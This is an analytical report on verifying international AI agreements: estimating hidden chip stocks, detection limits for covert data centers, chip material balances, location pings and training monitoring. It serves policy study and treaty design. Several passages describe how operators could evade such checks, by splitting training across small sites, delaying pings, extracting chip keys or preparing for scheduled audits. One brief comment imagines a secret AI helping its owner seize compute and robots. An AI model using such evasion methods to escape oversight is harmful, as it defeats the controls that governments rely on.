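The CIA stressed that the tubes could work in centrifuges. Every agency accepted this, but it did little to show which use was more likely. Suppose tubes meant for rockets would almost always match Iraq's rocket, and tubes meant for centrifuges would match it only one time in 20. For an analyst who started with even odds, the match should then have lowered the probability of centrifuges from 50% to about 5%. Iraq could have designed the tubes to support a cover story, which would make the match weaker evidence. But the Energy Department also considered the tubes too narrow and thick-walled to be a good choice for centrifuges.

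Underestimating Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War helped lead analysts to overestimate it in 2002. Before the war, they had treated the lack of evidence of a coordinated program as a sign that Iraq was years from a bomb. They then learned that Iraq had hidden a huge program and continued to deceive inspectors for several more years. By 2002 they feared another surprise, and the CIA attributed the lack of information partly to Iraqi concealment. When Iraq truthfully said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story.

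Analysts had reversed their assumption without getting much better evidence. The WMD Commission considered their initial suspicion reasonable, but found that it "hardened into a presumption" that evidence could hardly disprove. A better lesson from 1991 would have been to test several explanations for the same purchase or building, since the earlier error also came from deciding too soon, in that case by ruling out one technology.

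The Energy Department was right to reject the main evidence, the tubes, but it still wrongly believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because of other purchases, the movements of scientists and reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to come from forged documents. International inspectors, who returned to Iraq in the fall of 2002, also concluded before the invasion that the tubes were probably for rockets.

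### Yongbyon, 2010

On November 12, 2010, North Korean officials showed three visitors from Stanford University a new uranium enrichment plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Hecker (2010) reports in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that the officials said it contained 2,000 centrifuges. He had expected a "couple of dozen," according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010).

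The building was about 120 meters long, had a blue roof, and stood in the middle of a site that analysts had watched for years. Hecker had been inside it in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for reactor fuel. North Korea expelled inspectors in April 2009 and, according to its engineers, began installing the plant that month. Satellite images later showed the building but not what was inside. Analysts did identify a new reactor at the same complex from images taken before Hecker's later visit, because builders had dug a large pit for it in the open.

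Analysts had long suspected that North Korea was enriching uranium, partly because of its purchases abroad and its dealings with Pakistan. They were right but greatly underestimated the scale. North Korea had announced in September 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded, but one official told Hecker that nobody, including Hecker, had believed the announcement.

The visitors relied on their hosts for the exact number of centrifuges, but it fits what they saw. Each of the two halls was about 50 meters long and had six rows of centrifuges. A thousand centrifuges per hall would mean about 167 in each row, or one every 30 centimeters, which is enough room for machines that Hecker estimated were 20 centimeters wide. He could not confirm that the plant was running, and he warned that North Korea might have another one.

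### What made some estimates accurate

These cases cannot give a typical error rate, because people remember the spectacular successes and failures. They do suggest why some estimates were better than others. The most accurate ones used regular serial numbers, which recorded past production. Forecasts of Soviet missiles depended on what the government would choose to build, which even perfect knowledge of its factories would not have revealed. US officials took a similar risk when they forecast that Huawei would be able to produce "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026.

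Independent sources helped when analysts used them to correct one another. Engine and gearbox numbers were useful checks on estimates of tank production because different people had stamped them on different parts. Several agencies and many outside experts approved the missile forecasts, but they were judging the same thin evidence, so their agreement added little. For assault guns, analysts had an independent source but ignored it, so it didn't improve their estimates.

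People on the ground identified the purpose of Tarmiya and the contents of the blue-roofed building, neither of which images had revealed. But findings from a visit can quickly go out of date. Hecker saw an empty workshop in a building that held an enrichment plant less than three years later.

Analysts also judged official statements poorly. Khrushchev's exaggerations influenced the missile forecasts, and analysts rejected Iraq's true explanation of the tubes and North Korea's true announcement. In each case, they gave more weight to statements that fitted what they already believed.

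### Where AI differs

Serial numbers could in principle be as useful for counting AI chips as they were for counting tanks, if an outsider had a fairly random sample and the maker numbered its chips in order. But armies lose tanks on the battlefield, while a developer can keep its chips inside guarded buildings, and a maker can assign numbers at random. A serial number linked the Nvidia rack in Shanghai to Gigabyte, but it could not show how many other machines had reached China.

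Chips are also much easier to move than most of the equipment in these cases. Iraq's magnets had parts 4.5 meters across, which observers could spot on trucks. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would fit in 256 ordinary eight-chip servers. A very large data center leaves traces like Tarmiya's because its substation and cooling equipment are hard to hide, but its owner can move the chips elsewhere and leave the building standing.

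Civilian uses make AI hardware harder to interpret than nuclear equipment. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts dual use as a similarity between the two fields, since nuclear material can also fuel power plants. But ordinary companies buy far more AI chips than centrifuges, and the same chips can switch between serving a chatbot and training a secret model. Finding AI chips is therefore much weaker evidence of a hidden project than finding a centrifuge hall.

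AI development differs most from weapons production in its finished product. A factory has to build each tank, and an enrichment plant produces uranium that inspectors can weigh, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and run on chips other than those that trained it. Even inspectors who found every chip would need the developer's records or the model itself to learn what the chips had produced.

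## How large a hidden facility could remain undetected

Inspectors can only count chips in buildings they know about. A secret data center with 100,000 chips would use as much electricity as a large factory, while one with 100 would use no more than many ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, tried to find the size at which detection fails. Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, examines how governments could enforce an agreement to limit AI development. It concludes that finding hidden chips would become impractical sooner than monitoring known chips or tracking new ones would.

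### Power, cooling and similar sites

The table summarizes their description of sites with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e, at about 1 kilowatt per H100e. The top row uses the same arithmetic for 100,000 H100e, a size they discuss but do not describe in detail.

| H100e | Power | Cooling equipment | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many large chillers or cooling towers | Fewer than 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus heavy industry |
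| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centers, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 335–30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centers, plus millions of commercial customers in the United States alone |

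The data center counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought they had probably missed many corporate and Chinese sites. Koopmanschap and Barten give a minimum of 1,325 data centers above 1 MW, but the study supports a minimum of only 335, the low end of its range for data centers above 10 MW.

The estimated limit of easy detection is near 10 MW, mainly because of the cooling equipment. Cooling towers are usually worth their cost only above 5 to 10 MW. A building for 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look odd. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container, with air conditioning like that on 43% of American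 commercial buildings.

The change at 10 MW is less sharp than this suggests, because some very large data centers, such as Microsoft's Fairwater, also use air-cooled equipment. A site without cooling towers could therefore still be large.

Electricity records can help identify a hidden data center because data centers draw nearly constant power, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States has at least 137 of them, with an average capacity of about 75 MW, so a constant load of 10 MW is not unusual. Analysts also need the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the records. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the airspace. Sensors that detect vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching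 a country.

### Clymer's satellite image classifier

The main test of the 10 MW limit used a program by Joshua Clymer designed to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many data centers above 10 MW were in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If a program recognizes all *n* sites in a random sample, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

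highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

This is 26% for 10 sites and 3% for 100. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that recognized half of all data centers below 10 MW would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The true detection rate at that size could therefore be around 50%.

The sample contained no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range, which corresponds to 3,200 to 10,000 H100e at 1 kilowatt each. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on this single analysis, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites. They do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which can matter more than the detection rate when searching a whole country.

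### One hidden site among 10,000 buildings

Suppose one of 10,000 large buildings contains a hidden cluster. A program recognizes 95% of such clusters and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. On average it will flag about 100 ordinary buildings, so the probability that a flagged building is the hidden site is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9,999 × 0.01) = 0.9%

The program classifies 99% of buildings correctly, but a building it flags has only about a 1% chance of being the site. It is still useful because investigators would have to examine about 101 buildings instead of 10,000.

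A second source can make it much more probable that a flagged building holds a hidden cluster, if its errors are independent of the program's errors. If investigators check the flagged buildings against chip shipment records with the same error rates as the program, only about one ordinary building will remain on average, and the probability rises to 47%. A weaker source that detects 60% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary buildings would raise it to 10%.

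A cryptocurrency mine could mislead both visual detection and power monitoring, which Koopmanschap and Barten call independent, because it has large cooling equipment and a constant load. If half of the 100 wrongly flagged buildings are mines, and power monitoring always flags mines, about 50 false positives would remain after the second check. The probability that a flagged building is a hidden facility would then still be below 2%. Investigators would learn more from a source that can distinguish AI chips from other machines.

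Smaller sites are harder to find because there are more buildings to search. Among a million commercial buildings, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms. The detection rate would also be lower, since a site with 100 H100 equivalents has no distinctive equipment outside.

Disguising the site would also make an unsuccessful search less reassuring. If investigators initially saw a 50% chance that one of the buildings contained a hidden cluster, they might visit every flagged building and find nothing. That chance would then fall to about 5% if the detection rate were 95%, but only to 33% if it were 50%.

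### Sites that somebody is hiding

The 10 MW limit applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. For concealed sites, Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. An operator can disguise or suppress most of the signs that outsiders look for, and the public does not know what intelligence agencies can detect by combining their methods. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site with 100,000 H100e difficult to conceal, partly because larger sites employ more people who might talk. Their range is a judgment, since they did not test any hidden sites, and they say the effects of concealment are very uncertain.

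Iraq's Tarmiya plant makes the upper end of the range plausible. Its transformers could supply 132 MW, enough for more than 100,000 H100 equivalents, and American analysts saw the site during the Gulf War without recognizing its purpose. Analysts now have much better images, but also many more large industrial buildings with heavy power supplies to consider.

A site at the bottom of the range could still train a substantial model. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about nine times as much computation as DeepSeek used to train V3. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used would be below the 10 MW limit even if nobody tried to hide them.

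### Chips without a known owner

Another way to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster is to count the chips whose owners are unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million H100e worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to named companies. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, both small known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder. That would leave roughly a million H100e, their approximate upper limit for a hidden cluster.

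The chips in the remainder are untraced but not necessarily secret. Many probably belong to ordinary companies too small for Epoch AI to list, and the rest could be scattered among many buyers. Some may have been smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, although some of those chips could be counted under the companies that first bought them. A hidden cluster could reach the limit only if one secret operator controlled nearly all the untraced chips.

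The operator would also have to hide the building. Even with Nvidia's efficient Rubin chips, which need about 455 watts per H100e, a cluster of a million H100e would require about 455 MW before cooling. The operator would probably have trouble concealing the site long before running out of untraced chips.

The limit also has a serious gap, because knowing who bought a chip does not establish where it is. A company could move some of its chips to an undeclared facility, with or without its government's help, and they would still be among the 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced. The calculation leaves out any chips missing from the world total, such as any that Huawei made in secret.

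The number of untraced chips will probably grow with the world's stock. If about 5% of chips are untraced, that is 1 million in a stock of 20.2 million, but 10 million in a stock of 200 million. Investigators would have to trace a growing share of chips to keep the limit on a hidden facility's size from rising.

### Compute that fits below the limit

By Epoch AI's figures for computing equipment alone, 10 MW can power about 7,200 H100e with H100s or 22,000 with Rubin chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold 4.3 times as much compute after five years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability by three quarters each year, the site's effective training capacity would grow more than fivefold annually.

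The largest declared sites are growing faster than this limit. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 MW, or 30 times the 10 MW limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the leading one in June 2030 will need 9 GW, or 900 times the limit. A hidden 10 MW site could therefore train better models each year and still fall further behind the leading developers. Falling behind would make it less dangerous if the danger comes from overtaking everyone else, but not if it comes from reaching a certain capability.

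### Training spread over many sites

An operator might try to avoid detection by dividing a large cluster among many small sites. Training normally requires very fast links between chips, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. Clark (2025) describes Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo, which cuts the required network capacity by about a factor of 100. It exchanges parts of the model in turn instead of all at once, and the chips keep training during each exchange.

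Developers have trained models with related methods, but only fairly small ones. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, and the more recent Covenant-72B has 72 billion, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3. These examples show that training over slow connections can work, but they don't show how much efficiency a developer would lose when training a much larger model across many more sites.

Dividing a cluster makes each site harder to find but gives investigators more sites to discover. Suppose a single site with 100,000 H100e has an 80% chance of discovery. If the operator divides it into ten sites and discoveries are independent, the chance that investigators find at least one is below 80% only if the chance for each site is below:

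1 − (1 − 0.8)<sup>1/10</sup> = 15%

With 100 sites, the chance of detection for each would have to be below 1.6%. In practice the sites would probably share suppliers and staff, so one informant could expose them all. But investigators who found one site through satellite images might not learn how many others there were.

### The AI Futures Project's covert project

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters recommend the plan but do not predict that governments will adopt it. They also analyzed what would happen if China secretly kept some of its chips out of the agreement. Two figures for the size of this covert project now circulate, and they describe different things:

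- **1.5 million H100e** is the forecasters' median estimate of what China could divert if it began a year before the agreement and carried out the plan competently.
- **500,000 H100e** is the amount they assume the covert project has in one branch of the story.

Both figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of a project that exists today. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the figures are 0.75% and 0.25% of the total. The forecasters' 80% interval for the diversion is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute.

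One of them has said that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection. However, the interval covers what China could acquire without giving the United States clear proof of a violation. The estimate therefore seems to account for the risk of China being caught while diverting the chips, but not the risk of someone discovering the project later.

The forecasters think that other countries would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly consider a site with 100,000 H100e difficult to conceal. The forecasters are very confident that no covert project would remain by 2040, but that forecast depends on better lie detectors and verification technology. They describe their uncertainty as substantial and say that team members had different intuitions.

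Their stronger argument is that a covert project would be slow even if undetected. About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario go to AI research, so the project would have 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else combined. One reader asked why it would take more than ten years to make about a year's worth of progress when the agreement requires developers to publish their algorithms. The forecasters replied that the plan deliberately makes most progress depend on additional compute, which a covert project cannot copy.

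Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the case for the plan, also say that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up. They report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that could be declared. Outsiders may not have found all of these data centers, and Epoch AI's catalog of large sites is still far from complete.

A covert project might not need to keep up if the agreement failed first. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's own forecasters give the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman's main objection is that the scenario assumes the political change it needs, but the figure also matters for hidden compute, because a project that needs more than ten years would have almost even odds of outlasting an effective agreement.

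Some critics consider covert projects less of a threat than the forecasters do. In the AI Futures Project's discussion after publication, one commenter proposed destroying most AI chips and the factories that make them. The commenter put the chance that spies would then discover a covert project at over 70%, and expected most chips to fail after about five years. If chips did fail that quickly, a project without new supplies would lose most of its hardware well within ten years. Both numbers are guesses, but the scenario's covert project would need either durable chips or a continuing secret supply.

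The AI Futures Project replied that destroying declared chips could make hidden ones more valuable. It thought 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little strategic advantage in a world full of declared compute, but might give it a real advantage if everyone else had dismantled their chips. The commenter saw the opposite danger, that a secretly developed AI could help its owner seize large clusters and many robots if these already existed.

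Another commenter doubted that limits on large clusters would be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The forecasters expect progress to depend much more on compute than that scenario assumes. If they are wrong, a project could become dangerous with far fewer than the 10,000 H100e at which detection starts to fail.

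## Verification regimes that could use this evidence

An outsider estimating a secret stock of chips has no statement from the owner to compare with the evidence. If an agreement required owners to declare their chips, inspectors could check whether particular chips were where the owners said they were. This is much easier than estimating a hidden total, because a single contradiction can disprove a declaration. If the owner of the Nvidia rack found in Shanghai had formally declared that it was in Malaysia, inspectors could have used its serial number to disprove the declaration.

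A declaration system also makes a refusal to cooperate easier to interpret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that other countries could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. By contrast, operators in Yiwu broke no rule when they declined to talk to Bloomberg, so their refusal proved very little.

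### Nuclear inspections

Countries that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The operator of each site records how much material is there and every delivery and removal. Inspectors compare these records with one another, measure the material and calculate a material balance. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They don't have to measure the contents again if the seal is intact.

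Routine inspections cover declared sites, and inspectors need additional rights to look elsewhere. In Iraq, inspectors who checked only declared material missed a large weapons program. The IAEA can request a special inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member country can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another, although no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

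Satellite images help inspectors choose where to go. The IAEA routinely uses them to plan inspections and evaluate what governments have told it, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues report in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

North Korea's case shows how declarations, inspections and satellite images work together. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the work. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The samples were good evidence that the declaration was false, and the images showed inspectors where to look next, but nobody could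 calculate from this evidence how much plutonium North Korea had.

### A material balance for chips

Megaspeed started with no chips, so its balance needed only arrivals, departures and a count. An established owner also has an opening stock:

unexplained chips = recorded stock + arrivals − departures − counted stock

Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 400,000 chips, receives 150,000 and sends 30,000 abroad. It should then have 520,000, so if inspectors count 505,000, 15,000 are unexplained. The company might say those chips failed and it threw them away. Inspectors would therefore have to count scrapped chips as departures and examine them before anyone destroyed them. If 1% of 20 million chips failed each year, false claims of failure could hide up to 200,000 chips a year.

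Owners would also have to report each chip model separately, because a shortage of 100,000 H100e could consist of 40,000 B200s or about 670,000 H20s, and inspectors would look for them in different places.

To be useful, the balance has to be very precise. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 100,000 go missing. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors should raise the alarm when the unexplained number exceeds 1.645 standard errors. That level must also be 1.645 standard errors below 100,000, so:

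standard error = 100,000 ÷ (1.645 + 1.645) = about 30,000

This is 0.15% of the world's stock. A 90% interval is also 3.29 standard errors wide, so the smallest shortage that an estimate can reliably reveal is about equal to the width of its 90% interval. This rule is only approximate for the estimates in the table because their intervals are lopsided.

| Estimate | 90% interval, H100e | Width |
|---|---|---|
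| Compute available to Chinese developers (ChinaTalk) | 1.8–4.8 million | 3 million |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 290,000–1.6 million | 1.3 million |
| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.25–2.19 million | 940,000 |

Even the estimate for one American company is more than nine times too imprecise. Better modeling is unlikely to improve precision that much, so inspectors would need the owners' records and access to the chips.

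With that access, chips are easier to account for than some nuclear material, because inspectors can count chips one by one but have to measure plutonium in liquids and powders. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure its balance with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 260 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

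Most errors in a chip balance would come from the records. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Recording two days' shipments in the wrong period could create an apparent shortage of more than 100,000 H100e.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the register instead of counting every chip. If 100,000 of 20 million recorded chips were missing, 0.5% of the entries would be false, and a random sample of 600 entries would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.995<sup>600</sup>) of including at least one missing chip. However, honest mistakes would also turn up. If 0.1% of the entries were out of date, a sample of the same size would have a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling also cannot detect chips that were never in the register.

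### Four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Their demands vary considerably, but seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and six include satellite surveillance.

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods and group them by the access they require. A government can use satellite images, customs data, financial records, energy monitoring and whistleblowers without permission from the country it suspects. It needs that country's consent to inspect data centers, chip factories and developers, and it needs rules for chipmakers before chips can report their location or use. Each unilateral method has a known weakness. For example, an operator could place a data center inside a power plant or buy chips through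 shell companies. Wasil and colleagues hope the methods will cover one another's gaps, but leave it to later research to test this against people trying to cheat.

The precedent cited for rewarding whistleblowers comes from finance, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch received $83 million from a $415 million settlement. An employee who exposed a secret state project would take much greater risks than a banker who reports misconduct, so money alone might not be enough.

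Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking declared uses of compute and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

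Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They treat satellite images and public documents only as supplements. Lennart Heim, a co-author, had argued earlier that images reveal little about chips, so the two judgments are not independent. The three layers that depend on people could start soon, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

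*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) relies more on physical access. Inspectors could immediately visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, whereas most of the technical alternatives would take years to develop. This approach works less well for small sites, because several data centers of perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used together for one large training run.

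The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

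Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, a run on them would pass the lower threshold after 18 days and the upper one after about five years. The 16-chip limit is therefore well suited to preventing prohibited runs on a single unmonitored group of chips, but not to detecting every run that needs approval. Satellite images could never be used to enforce the limit, because it is hundreds of times below the size at which satellite searches start to fail.

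| Proposal | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Consent to inspections, rules for chipmakers | Resistance to determined cheating |
| Baker and colleagues | Monitoring devices that rivals trust, or staff willing to talk | Unsolved technical problems in the chip-based and sensor-based layers |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical access to data centers, a secure supply chain | Training spread over small sites |
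| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors with access to nearly all AI chips, led by the United States and China | Political will, and better algorithms that make 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP more dangerous |

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory because they think secret data centers may be hard to find. They also expect better distributed training methods to let developers split a training run across many buildings, which would make the size of any single building less informative. Chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate, and few companies make them.

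The best of these arguments is that there are few suppliers. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processor dies, and only three companies produce high-bandwidth memory at scale. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could record each chip before it left, then follow it through packaging and server assembly to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible for governments to stop production if they lost control of the system, because there are so few factories. They don't expect a secret factory to be able to make leading AI chips in the next few years.

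Searching for buildings is still necessary to find chips that left the factory before anyone recorded them. It also checks the tracking system, since a large undeclared data center would show that inspectors had missed a shipment or a factory. A government can also search by satellite when the other side refuses to cooperate, which is when it most needs evidence.

Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both, though they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. The case for chip tracking gets stronger as the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia alone will make more H100e in 2026 than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If so, tracking that began in January 2026 would have recorded more than half of the world's AI compute within about a year, though the untracked older chips would still have been enough for a large secret project.

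### A task for each kind of evidence

Declarations would make the methods used by outsiders more valuable, because investigators could ask each one a narrower question.

| Evidence | Task | What it cannot prove alone |
|---|---|---|
| Teardowns | Authenticate chips and find unlisted factories | How many chips exist |
| Customs data | Match departures from one country with arrivals in another | Who is using a missing chip |
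| Procurement records | Select sites for questions or visits | That a supplier delivered anything |
| Satellite and thermal images | Trigger inspections | Which chips are inside, or that a country has no hidden site |

An operator could try to pass a chip count by filling racks with broken or cheaper chips. To detect this, inspectors could open a random sample and compare the chips with the declared model. If 5% were fakes, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At 2025 prices, 59 H100s cost about $1.8 million, a small expense for an international agreement. If a teardown revealed a manufacturing process that no declared factory used, inspectors would know a factory was missing from the list, but not how much it had produced.

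If both governments had to declare serial numbers in customs records, inspectors could match a server that left Malaysia with one that arrived in Indonesia instead of comparing two monthly totals. They could also visit the buyer. The US State Department's Blue Lantern program already does this for American arms, checking buyers before the department issues a license, before shipment and after delivery, according to Wasil and colleagues.

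A tender for a large cluster in a county with no declared data center would justify asking the government about it and perhaps requesting to see the site, though the tender alone would not prove a violation.

Satellite images are most useful when inspectors can follow them up with a visit. Inspectors with a right of access could visit all of the about 101 buildings flagged in the earlier example, while outsiders could do little with the list. An agreement could also protect the satellites. Wasil and colleagues suggest that each side commit not to interfere with the other's monitoring, as in the START nuclear treaties.

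### Location checks in late 2026

A chip can report its location without GPS. A server at a known place sends it a message, or ping, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometers away, would take at least 37 milliseconds to reply. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster. The weak point, as Scher and Thiergart explain, is the chip's cryptographic key, since anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer on the chip's behalf. A ping also doesn't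 show who is renting the chip.

In 2025, Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The Commerce Department uses the tool's records in its audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips and would become mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). That is less than 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The mandate is unlikely to reach smuggled chips, because their owners have a strong incentive not to install the tool.

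Congress has considered making such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In mid-November, negotiators were still deciding whether to include the act.

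Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Audits at the buyer's site, attestations by a trusted company and pings would all qualify. The department could also record each exported chip's location and user, which would supply the "recorded stock" for a material balance. But the requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so the record could not support an agreement in which China and the United States checked each other.

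Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that audits are only one option in the version the committee passed, and need only be "periodic". An owner who knew the date could move chips back before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, because the calculation for a random sample no longer holds if the owner can prepare for it. The timetable is also slow, since under Huizenga's text the department could take up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them.

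In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

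### Monitoring what chips do

Location checks can't show whether a declared chip is answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. Scher and Thiergart propose a kind of material balance for computing time. An operator would record what its chips did, and inspectors would verify as much of the record as they could:

unverified chip-hours = number of chips × hours − verified chip-hours

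The chip-hours that inspectors leave unverified must be too few for a prohibited training run. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verified 95% of them, the other 1.08 million would be enough for about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with the chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. That exceeds the limit in the draft treaty. To rule out a run above the limit, inspectors would have to verify about 97% of the chip-hours at this site, and more than 99.8% at a site with 200,000 chips.

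One way to verify the record is to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results, which would require a data center that both sides trust not to leak the code. Another is to measure the chips from outside. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised work. Such measurements could help inspectors choose which records to examine, but they are not reliable enough to rule out deliberate cheating.

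Inspectors could avoid some of this work by limiting what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for ordinary large-scale training across groups. Training methods that need less communication, such as Streaming DiLoCo, would weaken this barrier. A group of 128 H100s could also reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months.

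For finer control, engineers could attach a secure processor to each AI chip and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Secrecy and sovereignty

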